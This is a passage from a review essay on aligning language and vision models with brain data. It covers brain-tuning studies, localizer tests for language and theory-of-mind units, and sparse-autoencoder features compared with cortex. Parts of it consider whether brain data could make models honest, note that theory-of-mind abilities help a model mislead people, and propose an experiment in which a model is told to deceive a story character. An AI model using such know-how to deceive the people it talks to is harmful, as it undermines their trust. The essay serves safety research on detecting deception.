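The gains from brain-tuning are harder to interpret. The tuned and preserving versions differ in two ways, because the tuned version had matching recordings and the preserving version had the reversal, which may have harmed it. For GPT-2 and *Harry Potter*, tuning significantly raised brain alignment for only two of eight people, yet the tuned models clearly did better than the preserving ones on language. Comparing the tuned models with the original avoids the reversal problem, and the tuned models did significantly better in four of six of those comparisons.

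### Tuning on sound, film and logic problems

The term "brain-tuning" comes from earlier work on speech. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) trained three speech models to predict fMRI responses from eight people who had each heard 6.4 hours of stories. Alignment with higher language areas rose by 30 percent in two of the models, Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT, but not significantly in the third, Whisper. All three got better at tasks such as recognizing speech and identifying words. One model also got slightly better at recognizing emotion from a voice, while the other two got slightly worse.

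This study had good controls. Neither shuffled recordings nor more training on the same audio produced the gains, and tuning on the activations of a larger speech model generally helped less than tuning on brain recordings. When Moussa and colleagues tuned the speech models on activations from text models, performance improved on the two tasks that brain-tuning had helped most. The recordings may therefore have supplied information about language that is also available from text.

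Whisper's abilities improved after tuning even though its brain score did not rise significantly. The share of that score that came from simple sound features fell, so tuning may have changed what the score measured without changing its size.

Policzer, Braunstein and Toneva (2025), in *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition*, used fMRI from six people who watched *Friends* to tune a model that processes audio and video. They trained it to predict activity in the superior temporal sulcus, a region involved in reading other people's intentions and feelings. This raised the model's alignment with that region, whereas further training on *Friends* without brain data did not, so the recordings contributed to the gain. The tuned model also became significantly better at detecting sarcasm in sitcoms, even when clips from *Friends* were excluded from the test, but it did not improve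 at judging sentiment and emotion in YouTube videos of people talking to the camera.

Xiao, Du and Lin (2026), in *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, studied logic rather than perception. Ten people had judged 70 arguments containing invented words while in a brain scanner, for example whether Ken must be pink if he is a "blon" and all blons are pink. The researchers fine-tuned ten language models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on the correct answers. They then repeated the training with an added term that rewarded similarity to activity in the brain's reasoning areas. Adding this term raised accuracy on new problems by 0.5 to 6.4 percentage points, with an average of 2.2.

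The paper's abstract reports a gain of up to 13 points. That figure compares the best of five runs (83.7 percent) with the best of five others (70.5 percent), for one model on one kind of problem, so the average is a better guide.

In a separate experiment, Xiao and colleagues used directions calculated from the brain data to steer six models that had answered incorrectly. This corrected every wrong answer, but the procedure needed to know the right answer in advance, because it checked the model's answer every few steps and stopped once it was correct. Replacing the recordings with random data worked less well. An averaged direction also helped four of the six models on new problems, which is more convincing because it did not depend on knowing each answer.

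It is unclear what the brain data added. Participants answered by pressing one of two buttons, and the areas studied included the precentral gyrus, which contains the motor cortex, so the recordings may partly reveal the answer. Xiao and colleagues report that brain data worked better than targets built from the answers, which suggests that answer information doesn't fully explain the effect of the brain data.

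*Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) found that tuning on fMRI also improved predictions of electrode recordings, so the models had learned something that was not specific to fMRI. *Stacked Regression using Off-the-shelf, Stimulus-tuned and Fine-tuned Neural Networks* (2025) reports mixed results from tuning Llama on brain responses to films. In *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States*, Andric (2025) steered a language model along directions derived from brain recordings. The direction with a robust effect tracked word frequency, so a direction derived from the brain need not be related to what people value.

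### Monkey recordings and adversarial images

The most safety-relevant gain from brain data came from vision. In 2022 Joel Dapello and colleagues trained image-recognition networks to resemble recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. According to the summary in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024), the networks became better aligned with human neural data and more robust to adversarial attacks. A plausible reason is that such attacks exploit fine detail that hardly affects the neurons, so a network trained to match the neurons relies less on that detail. Conversely, the pilot by Prince and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network was better at controlling monkey neurons than an ordinary one.

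*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) compared more than 600 vision models on eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. More ordinary training raised brain scores only up to a plateau. Alternating ordinary training with training on brain data raised them moderately further, and the gains carried over to other datasets and types of recording. The gains grew with the number of recordings and had not clearly levelled off. The exception was one noisy EEG dataset, where tuning slightly lowered the scores. The main findings concern brain scores, so the evidence for robustness still comes largely from the earlier work.

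Human vision is a good model for robustness, but it is less obvious that human brains set a good standard for honesty.

### Moral judgment and the case for human values

Karpov and colleagues tried to test moral judgment directly. They used fMRI recordings from people who read about intentional and accidental wrongdoing and rated how moral each action was. They fine-tuned four language models on ETHICS, a benchmark of moral questions, with and without the recordings. The table gives average accuracy on the ETHICS questions about common-sense morality.

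| Model | ETHICS only | ETHICS and fMRI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| BERT-large | 59.2% | 62.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% | 80.6% |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% | 52.9% |

Fine-tuning had no consistent benefit. The results varied widely between runs, and some averages come from only three or four of them. More importantly, fine-tuning did not significantly raise brain scores. BERT-large's score, for instance, went from 0.217 to 0.213. Because the experiment didn't produce more brain-like models, it can't show whether such models would judge differently.

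These brain-tuning studies tested language, speech, sarcasm, logic and multiple-choice moral judgment. None measured honesty, compliance with harmful requests or the pursuit of goals. Even a large gain on the ETHICS benchmark would be weak evidence about a model's conduct, because a model can identify what people consider wrong and do it anyway.

The hope that brain data would carry human values into a model therefore rests mostly on theory. The roadmap by Mineault and colleagues argues that recordings contain information about how people reach decisions. *Inducing human like biases in moral reasoning LMs*, a LessWrong post about the same project, adds two arguments. Fine-tuning on brain data might make human-like features easier for a model to use, so that later training builds on them. A language model also learns from many writers and can imitate many characters, and brain data might favor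 the more human-like ones, much as evidence favors one hypothesis over another in Bayes' rule.

The comparison with Bayes' rule also shows the argument's main weakness. Suppose a model could imitate either an honest person or a con artist. After training on recordings $D$, the odds would be

$$\frac{P(\text{honest} \mid D)}{P(\text{con artist} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{honest})}{P(D \mid \text{con artist})} \times \frac{P(\text{honest})}{P(\text{con artist})}$$

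An honest person and a con artist presumably follow a radio story in much the same way. If recordings made during the story are equally likely from either, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. Recordings made while people decide whether to keep a promise when doing so would hurt them might be four times as likely from the honest person, which would turn even odds into four to one in favor of honesty.

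Most of the large datasets are of the uninformative kind. The conference tutorial *Brain-Inspired AI 2.0* (Oota, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) lists five video datasets, all recorded during passive viewing, and eight audio datasets, five of them recorded during passive listening. The participants in these passive recordings had little to decide and nothing to gain by lying. The data for the moral judgment study came closer to being informative, but its participants judged other people's actions rather than choosing their own.

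Even with better data, a model that matched a person's brain perfectly would have that person's capacity to lie as well as their reasons not to. Some of the abilities that brain-tuning might improve are useful for both honest communication and deception. For example, detecting sarcasm requires noticing that a speaker means something other than the literal words, and someone who understands how listeners do this can mislead them more easily.

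Researchers could train a model on recordings of people acting honestly, but they would have to pick those people by their behavior, and training on the behavior alone might work just as well. To test this fairly, they could record people who can earn money by lying. They would then tune one copy of a model on the honest participants' choices and recordings, a second on the same choices with shuffled recordings, and a third on the choices alone. If the first copy's brain score rose and it was also more honest than the other two in unfamiliar situations, the recordings would have contributed something beyond the choices.

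## Finding language and theory-of-mind units with a brain-imaging test

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about other people's beliefs, wishes and intentions. A speaker needs it to mislead someone, for example, because they have to work out what the listener believes. Neuroscientists have a short scanner test that shows which parts of a person's brain theory of mind engages. The test needs only two sets of stimuli, so researchers can also run it on a language model without any brain recordings.

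### The localizer in people

The exact location of the language areas varies from person to person, so neuroscientists find them separately in each person with a test called a localizer. In the version that Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues introduced in 2010, people in an fMRI scanner read ordinary sentences and strings of pronounceable non-words, such as "LUT REE UMLY LOND". Both involve looking at letters and sounding them out, but only the sentences have meaning. The voxels that respond more to sentences than to non-words make up that person's language network.

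The theory-of-mind localizer contrasts ten false-belief stories with ten false-photograph stories. In the classic false-belief story, Sally leaves her toy in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the reader must say where Sally will look for it. In a false-photograph story, a photograph or map shows a scene that has since changed. Both kinds of story require readers to distinguish an outdated version of the world from the current one, but the outdated version is somebody's belief only in the false-belief stories. The brain areas that respond more to false-belief stories lie mainly where the temporal and parietal lobes meet and along the midline of the cortex. A third localizer often contrasts hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. It finds the multiple demand network, which is more active during difficult problems of many kinds.

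Patients with brain damage provide evidence that a task depends on a particular area. People with damage confined to the language areas have serious trouble with language but largely keep their arithmetic, general reasoning and theory of mind. The preserved abilities matter as much as the lost ones because they show that the damage did not make thinking harder in general.

### The same contrast in a language model

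AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave ten language models 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. They recorded every number that each layer passed on to the next. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, that makes 32 layers of 4,096 units, or 131,072 in all. For each unit they computed Welch's t, which divides the difference between the average responses by the uncertainty in that difference:

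$$t = \frac{\bar{a}_{S} - \bar{a}_{N}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_S^2}{n_S} + \dfrac{s_N^2}{n_N}}}$$

Here $\bar{a}_S$ and $\bar{a}_N$ are the unit's average activations for sentences and non-words, $s^2$ is the variance of each set, and $n$ is the number of stimuli in it. Take three invented units and four stimuli of each kind:

| Unit | Sentences | Non-words | Difference in averages | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
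| A | 5, 6, 7, 6 | 2, 3, 2, 1 | 4 | 6.9 |
| B | 100, 140, 120, 120 | 110, 130, 100, 120 | 5 | 0.5 |
| C | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 4, 5, 4, 5 | −3 | −7.3 |

The localizer selects unit A. Unit B has a larger difference in average response, but its responses vary so much that the difference is weak evidence that it distinguishes the two sets. Unit C distinguishes them as reliably as A does, but it responds more strongly to non-words.

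AlKhamissi and colleagues kept the units with the highest t values, at most 1 percent of the total, or about 1,311 in the Llama model. Any network has a top 1 percent, even one with random weights, so the selection alone doesn't show that these units matter for language. To test that, they set the selected units to zero, measured how much the models' language performance dropped, and compared this with the drop from zeroing equally large random sets of the remaining units.

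Zeroing the selected units, 0.125 percent of the total, caused a large drop on three language benchmarks (an effect size of 0.8 standard deviations, against 0.1 for random units). When 1 percent were zeroed, a Mistral model continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfool", but when random units were zeroed instead, it wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". The selected units also responded to new material much as the human language network does, most strongly to sentences and least to non-words, with scrambled real words and grammatical nonsense in between. They predicted recordings from that network better than random units did, at least when the encoding model used only a small share of the units.

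The other two localizers worked much less well. The researchers again zeroed the top 1 percent of units, this time in versions of the models trained to follow instructions. In three of ten models, zeroing the multiple-demand units hurt performance on harder mathematics problems more than zeroing random units did, which was the expected effect. In four of ten, zeroing the theory-of-mind units hurt performance on false-belief questions more than zeroing random units did.

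### Whether zeroing explains the language result

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) disputes even the language result. A unit's activation is rarely exactly zero, so setting it to zero can push the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, and performance may then fall regardless of what the unit does. The concern is greatest for outliers, units whose values can be 20 times those of others in the same layer. Even rounding these values can ruin a model's performance. If the localizer selected outliers, zeroing them would severely damage the model's language performance without showing that they had anything to do with language.

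A unit's t does not depend on the size of its responses. This answers part of the objection from Hanna and colleagues, who argue that methods based on activation differences tend to find outliers because of their size. Multiplying all of unit A's responses by 20 would leave its t at 6.9, and the localizer does not select unit B despite its huge values. The localizer would still select an outlier that reliably responds more to sentences, and random sets are a poor safeguard against that. If 100 of the 131,072 units were outliers, a random set of 164 (0.125 percent) would contain at least one only about an eighth of the time. Control units from the same layers with responses of similar size would have been a fairer comparison.

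The models did not reproduce the second half of the patient evidence. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units fails every task given in words because it can't understand the question. The same failures would occur whether removing the units destroyed a language network or broke the whole model.

Hanna and colleagues looked instead for the circuits behind particular tasks. After "The keys on the cabinet", a model should continue with "are", and after "The key on the cabinet" with "is". They ran the model on the first phrase but gave everything outside the candidate circuit the activations it had for the second. If the circuit is complete, the model still says "are". They measured this as

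$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m - m_\varnothing}$$

where $m$ is the full model's preference for the right answer, $m_\varnothing$ its preference when every activation comes from the second phrase, and $m_C$ its preference when only the circuit keeps its own activations. With invented values of 0.8, −0.6 and 0.6, the circuit recovers 1.2/1.4, or 86 percent, of the performance. They accepted circuits that reached 85 percent.

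They did this in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Some tasks tested formal competence, such as grammar and word meaning, and others tested functional competence, such as reasoning or recalling facts, a distinction from *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023). Two language circuits typically shared 15 percent of their combined connections, hardly more than the 11 percent that a language circuit shared with a circuit for facts or reasoning. If models had one language network, the language circuits should largely coincide. The two kinds of task separated more clearly when one task's circuit was run on another task. A language circuit typically recovered 11 percent of the performance on another language task, while circuits recovered only 1 or 5 percent on tasks of the other kind, depending on the direction. Both results are evidence against a single shared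 network like the one in the brain, though the second is compatible with some shared mechanisms.

A newer study, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), found a much sharper division. It tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem had a twin with a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers scored each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between the twins by how sensitive the answer was to that neuron. For each task, they took the top 0.1 percent of neurons and tested how other tasks were affected when those neurons received their activations from the twin problem.

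Ablating the neurons from one task lowered accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by 25.9 percentage points on average, and on tasks in other domains by 2.5. The researchers repeated the test in one of the models with two other kinds of ablation. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

| What replaced the activations | Language neurons, other language tasks | Language neurons, other domains | Social neurons, other social tasks | Social neurons, other domains |
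|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values from the twin problem | 19.6 | 0.4 | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| Average values | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Zero | 8.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The choice of replacement values changes the size of the effect by a factor of two to four. Values from the twin problem do the most damage because they push the model toward a specific wrong answer. They also make the other domains look less affected than they may be, since a grammar neuron probably has nearly the same value for 86 + 15 as for 86 + 16, so swapping the two changes little. The rows for averages and zeros don't have this problem, and they still show at least ten times as much damage to language as to the other domains. Patients show the same pattern, which a general breakdown can't explain.

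Han and colleagues' finding is good evidence that large models have specialized language neurons, but it supports the localizer only indirectly, because they found the neurons another way. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2025) provides a more direct check. It describes language models built from four modules, each first trained on its own domain (language, logic, social reasoning or world knowledge), so the units a localizer picks can be compared with the known role of each module. The language localizer consistently picked units in the language module, and the multiple-demand localizer picked mainly units in the logic module. This is a fairly easy test, since the builders had separated the abilities in advance.

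### Weak controls and a weak contrast for theory of mind

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested the other two localizers more stringently. In each of 11 language models and five vision-language models, the researchers zeroed 1 percent of the units, choosing the top units, the bottom units, or one of 15 random sets. Zeroing the top units did not hurt performance significantly more than zeroing the controls on any of the six benchmarks. On a mathematics benchmark, zeroing the bottom units did significantly more damage than zeroing the top ones. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, zeroing units from the arithmetic localizer did more damage than zeroing units from the theory-of-mind localizer.

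The result for the bottom units may be explained by how they were selected. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the least active, but they are the units with the lowest t, like unit C in the example. In the arithmetic localizer, these units respond more to sums such as 7 + 12 than to sums such as 143 + 178, and a model may well depend on them for mathematics. The other two findings are harder to dismiss. If theory-of-mind units are no more important for false-belief questions than random units, and less important than arithmetic units, the localizer has not found units specialized for theory of mind.

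One likely reason is that ten stories of each kind are too few. Even if no unit had a real preference, about 1 percent would reach a t-value of 2.55 by chance, and the researchers keep exactly 1 percent of units. Ten stories are enough in a brain partly because neuroscientists already know roughly where to look.

The theory-of-mind contrast may also be weak in itself. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) ran all three localizers on a model they had trained to keep similar units close together. Selectivity, measured as d′ (the difference between the average responses in standard deviations), was 1.39 for language, 0.54 for multiple demand and 0.15 for theory of mind. If the responses follow a normal distribution, a random sentence produces more activity than a random non-word string 84 percent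 of the time, while a false-belief story produces more than a false-photograph story only 54 percent of the time.

### More stories and closer controls

*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models use the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatics, the ability to understand what a speaker means beyond the literal words. The study used 1,400 new stimuli, which GPT-5 wrote based on materials from brain-imaging studies. Some controls closely match their target versions. In one story, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes the offer to 1 euro, and Ben rejects it. The target question is what Ben believes about Nora, and the control question is how much money he will have.

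They tried eight localizers on 20 models. On average, zeroing the theory-of-mind units lowered performance by 0.25 log-odds on theory-of-mind tasks and 0.30 on pragmatic tasks. For a model that gets 70 percent right, a drop of 0.25 is a loss of about 5.5 percentage points. But zeroing the control units did nearly as much harm. Zeroing the theory-of-mind units lowered performance by only 0.06 and 0.07 more, or a little over one percentage point. These differences were credibly above zero, but most of the effect seems to have come from two sets of stories, about false beliefs and economic games.

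The study addresses the shortage of stories but not the objection to zeroing. Its control units were those with t values closest to zero, such as unit B, and that rule doesn't exclude outliers. Some of the damage in either group could therefore come from the ablation itself. The researchers also predicted that the theory-of-mind units would matter more for pragmatics than for basic language tasks, but the data did not establish this.

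Zeroing the units hurt entity tracking, the ability to remember which object is in which box, about as much as it hurt theory of mind. This also casts doubt on what the units do. A model has to follow the toy from the basket to wherever Anne puts it to answer questions about Sally, so a unit could be essential for false-belief questions without representing a belief. *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters* (Petrova, 2025), a PsyPost article, reports similar evidence from another study, which traced social reasoning to a tiny set of parameters closely tied to how models handle word order and context.

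Han and colleagues avoided zeroing, but their results for social reasoning are also inconclusive. It gave the weakest result of the four domains they tested. Intervening on its neurons lowered accuracy by 7.9 points on other social tasks and by 2.0 points on tasks in other domains, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). Most of the nine social tasks also had little to do with false beliefs. Three were about emotions, such as how Ali feels after winning a competition, and two were about whether an act was moral or appropriate.

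### From a unit to the ability to mislead

Researchers can find out whether a model can answer false-belief questions by asking it, without a localizer. A theory-of-mind unit could instead show them where to look inside the model while it does something else, such as negotiating with a customer. This would require that the unit represent what the other person believes and that the model use this information when choosing its words. The experiments so far test neither requirement. Their questions are nearly all about characters in a story, and the one set of stimuli that included deceitful remarks, in the study by Tsvilodub and colleagues, did not yield units with the predicted effect.

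A better test could use two versions of Sally's story. In one, she is away when Anne moves the toy from the basket to a box, and in the other, she watches. The toy ends up in the same place, so only Sally's belief differs. Researchers would run the model on the first version and give the candidate units the activations they had in the second. If those units carry Sally's belief, the model should answer that she will look in the box, and its answer about where the toy really is should stay the same. Swapping the activations of units that track objects, or of a similar number of other units in the same layers, should not have this effect.

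The model would then talk to Sally, with instructions either to help her find the toy or to keep her from finding it. To help her, it has to correct her if she was away when the toy was moved, but can stay silent if she watched. To deceive her, it can stay silent if she was away, but has to invent a story if she watched. If swapping the units changed the model's messages in this way, the units would be part of how it models the person it is talking to. The same units should matter under both instructions, so even a clear result would not show whether the model would help or deceive Sally without instructions.

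## Sparse features in language models and in cortex

A localizer can find only what its designers thought to contrast. Researchers who don't know in advance what to look for often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks a network's activations into thousands of features that people then try to name. Neuroscientists have begun to use these features in encoding models, hoping to get a list of what a brain area responds to instead of only a brain score.

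### How a layer can hold more concepts than units

A language model has to represent far more concepts than it has units in a layer. According to the superposition hypothesis, it gives each concept a direction in the space of activations and lets the directions overlap. The activation vector $x$ is then a sum

$$x = \sum_j a_j f_j$$

where $f_j$ is the direction for concept $j$ and $a_j$ is how strongly the concept is present. Most of the $a_j$ are zero at any moment.

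Suppose a layer with two units stores three concepts in directions 120 degrees apart: "dog" at (1, 0), "law" at (−0.5, 0.87) and "rain" at (−0.5, −0.87). A text with "dog" at strength 2 produces the activation (2, 0). Taking the dot product with each direction gives 2 for dog, −1 for law and −1 for rain, and discarding the negative values leaves only dog, at the correct strength. If dog and law are both present at strength 1, the results are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the right concepts are recovered but at half their strength. If all three are present at strength 1, they cancel to (0, 0), the same activation as when none is present. Superposition therefore works only while few concepts are active at once. It also makes single units hard to interpret, since the first unit here rises for dog and falls for both law and rain.

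An SAE tries to recover the directions from the activations alone. Its encoder computes feature activations $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its decoder rebuilds the original as $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$. There are often 16 to 64 times as many features as units. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

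The first term is the reconstruction error. The second sums the feature activations, so it penalizes explanations that use many features. In the example, an SAE could rebuild (2, 0) perfectly as 2 parts dog, or as 3 parts dog, 1 part law and 1 part rain, because equal amounts of all three cancel. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the first solution has a loss of 0.2 and the second 0.5, so training favors the simpler one.

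*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to neuroscience work by Bruno Olshausen and David Field in 1996 and 1997. They showed that sparse coding, which represents many possible signals by activating a few neurons at a time, can explain which patterns the simple cells of visual cortex respond to.

### Predicting cortex from sparse features

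In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) used fMRI data from eight people who each viewed up to 10,000 photographs. They trained an SAE on every layer of six vision models. For each voxel, they then found the single feature whose activity across the photographs was most similar to the voxel's, without fitting any weights. The highest similarity was 0.76, but the average was 0.24, or about 6 percent of the variance. Choosing the best match from so many features inflates the scores only slightly, since the best of several hundred thousand unrelated features would reach about 0.05 across 9,000 photographs. The features that matched brain areas for faces, bodies, scenes, words and food mostly responded to pictures of those things.

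Other ways of decomposing a vision model may match brain activity better than SAEs do. *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026) describes images by a set of visual prototypes, which predicted fMRI responses better than an SAE trained on the same kind of network features. The SAE's features roughly captured the preferences of some brain areas. *BrainExplore* (2025) instead trains an SAE directly on brain activity. About 10,000 measured responses were too few, so it added about 120,000 that an encoding model had predicted from images. More than 90% of the training data therefore came from a neural network, and some features may describe that network rather than the brain.

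In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) used high-resolution brain scans of eight people who heard 200 sentences three times each. Their features came from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They preferred a "Matryoshka" SAE, which learns nested sets of features from general to detailed. They also added surprisal, a measure of how improbable the model found each sentence. For each voxel, one regression picked a few features and another fitted their weights. An average of 18 features predicted responses to held-out sentences about as well as the layer's 2,304 units did. Features taken from mismatched sentences did worse.

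Surprisal alone was enough to predict activity in voxels that responded most to difficult sentences, but predicting activity in voxels that responded most to abstract sentences also required the SAE features. Among 160 of these latter voxels, 20 per person, a feature for scenery lowered the predicted response in 156 and a feature for emotions raised it in 144. Earlier work with human ratings had shown what these voxels respond to, so this was partly a test of whether the method could recover a known answer.

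Lepori and colleagues then examined voxels that responded reliably but whose responses weren't explained by difficulty or abstractness. They found a cluster of 32 that shared ten features, mostly about people and relationships, and searched 1,490 further voxels for the same profile without using their location. In five of the eight people, 143 of the 178 matching voxels (80 percent) lay in a left temporoparietal area that theory-of-mind stories usually activate, compared with 23 percent of the well-predicted voxels that didn't match. This is good evidence that the profile is real, because nothing in the search favored that area. The evidence linking it to theory of mind is weaker, because the area's boundaries came from other people's scans and a sentence can mention people without requiring anyone to reason about their beliefs.

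Naming the features also revealed a shortcut. One of the two most common features in the language areas tracked the number of tokens in a sentence. Because every sentence had the same number of words, the feature in effect measured how many rare words the model had split into pieces. An ordinary brain score would have counted this as alignment without showing that it came from token count.

The encoding models relied disproportionately on the 128 most general features, 0.4 percent of the total. Lepori and colleagues interpret this as a deeper correspondence between brains and models, but they acknowledge that voxels may be too coarse to show a preference for fine detail.

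Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, asked which kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature matter most for predicting brain activity. They used fMRI from eight people who had listened to about six hours of stories. GPT-4 labelled the SAE features of GPT-2 XL as semantic, syntactic, lexical, prediction-related or other. Two graduate students checked 500 features per layer and moved 11 percent of the "semantic" ones to other categories. The table shows how well different sets of features from layer 24 predicted brain responses to held-out stories.

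| Features | Correlation | Share of full score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.304 | 100% |
| Semantic | 0.285 | 94% |
| Random, with the same total variance as the semantic set | 0.213 | 70% |
| Random, same number | 0.198 | 65% |
| All except semantic | 0.189 | 62% |

Semantic features do clearly better than random ones. They reach 94 percent, but the non-semantic features still reach 62 percent on their own because the sets carry overlapping information. Only about half of the variance that the full model explains is unique to the semantic features.

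Guo and colleagues also tested whether the features match known maps of meaning in the cortex. They used three earlier research programs to predict which of five brain regions would respond more strongly to each of five kinds of meaning, such as emotion or location. They marked 10 of the 25 combinations of region and meaning as likely. The predictions correlated at 0.72 with the observed scores, and six of the seven significant combinations were among the ten. Ratings of single words, such as concreteness ratings, gave a correlation of 0.31, which was not significant.

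Some of the paper's numbers conflict. It reports seven significant combinations but lists eight. It also says that removing the semantic features lowered the explained variance by 0.14, although the full model explained only 0.092. The advantage over random features doesn't depend on either figure, but the match with the maps needs to be replicated.

### Describing a voxel or a neuron and testing the description

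In these studies, people or language models named the features after reading text that activated them. A stricter test is to write new text that fits the name and see whether the brain responds. Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, did this with three people who had each listened to 20 hours of stories in a scanner. The researchers fitted an encoding model to each voxel and found the short phrases for which it predicted the strongest responses. A language model summarized these phrases in a short description, such as "food preparation", and wrote new stories in which each paragraph focused on one description. The same three people then read the stories in the scanner.

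Of 51 voxels, 41 responded more to their own paragraph than to the others. If the descriptions had been useless, about half would have. The average increase was 0.2 standard deviations, while the estimated maximum was usually between 0.4 and 0.7. Paragraphs on related subjects often raised responses too, so the voxels respond to a broader range of subjects than their descriptions suggest. One voxel's description was "birthdays", but Antonello and colleagues think it more plausibly responds to something broader, such as social gatherings.

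They also tried to separate three areas that all respond to places. The first set of stories activated all three. They then wrote stories meant to activate one area and suppress the other two, and this worked for two of the areas, using names of locations for one and unappetizing food for the other. A description can therefore pass the test and still be a strange summary of what an area does. Results in the prefrontal cortex varied between people. New stories significantly activated 47 of 73 small candidate areas in one person and 21 of 128 in another.

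Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, applied a similar procedure to single neurons in monkeys, 438 in V1 and 205 in V4. They used a "digital twin", an encoding model of the recorded neurons, to find the 15 photographs out of 1.2 million predicted to excite each neuron most. For neurons with enough baseline activity, they also found the 15 predicted to suppress it most. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro captioned the photographs and condensed the captions into one description, such as a glossy, eye-like shape. An image generator then made new pictures from the description. The researchers rotated, resized and shifted each picture to get the most extreme predicted response, and did the same with random photographs. The table gives the share of neurons for which at least one picture reached the target.

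| Target, relative to natural photographs | From the description | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, below the 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, below the 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The descriptions of V1 neurons mentioned edges, orientation and fine or coarse patterns, matching what decades of experiments had already established. However, the researchers used the digital twin both to choose the original photographs and to evaluate the results, and no monkey saw the new pictures, so the test shows only that the descriptions fit the twin. Pictures selected with a twin that predicts well may still fail to control the real neurons, though the researchers built the V4 twin on an adversarially trained network, the kind that did better in the pilot by Prince and colleagues.

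Fluent descriptions can also make a weak signal look stronger. In *Can neurons speak?*, Marin-Llobet, Hakim and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn the activity of mouse neurons into sentences about what the mouse was viewing. The model writes grammatical sentences even when the neural activity contains little information about the image. For photographs the system had not been trained on, the sentences averaged a similarity of 0.282 to the correct caption and 0.222 to captions of other photographs.

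AI researchers usually test the names of SAE features less directly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical version, in which one language model reads up to 15 passages that strongly activate a feature and describes what they share. A second model receives the description and 100 other passages, and has to pick out the half that activate the feature. This is easier than the brain test because the inactive passages are random, so a vague description such as "legal language" could score well for a feature that responds only to contracts. It is odd that the stricter test is used on brains, since running new text through a language model costs almost nothing, while a new brain scan is slow and expensive.

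Researchers can also intervene on the features. For example, they can replace the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. This tests whether the features separate one fact from another inside the model. Scanning people while they follow a story cannot test this for the brain.

### Readable features without learning

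Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomized weights. In the largest model, descriptions of features from the random copies scored about as well as descriptions of features from the trained model. When the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. The features from the random copies were therefore readable because each word keeps its own vector, which is also why a probe can work on a randomized BERT. Features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from the trained model became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The usual score doesn't capture this difference, so a high score doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model learned.

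Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations, which they built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct number of features. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance but found only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth type found 43 percent. Lepori and colleagues used two types of SAE, both among the three that found less than 10 percent.

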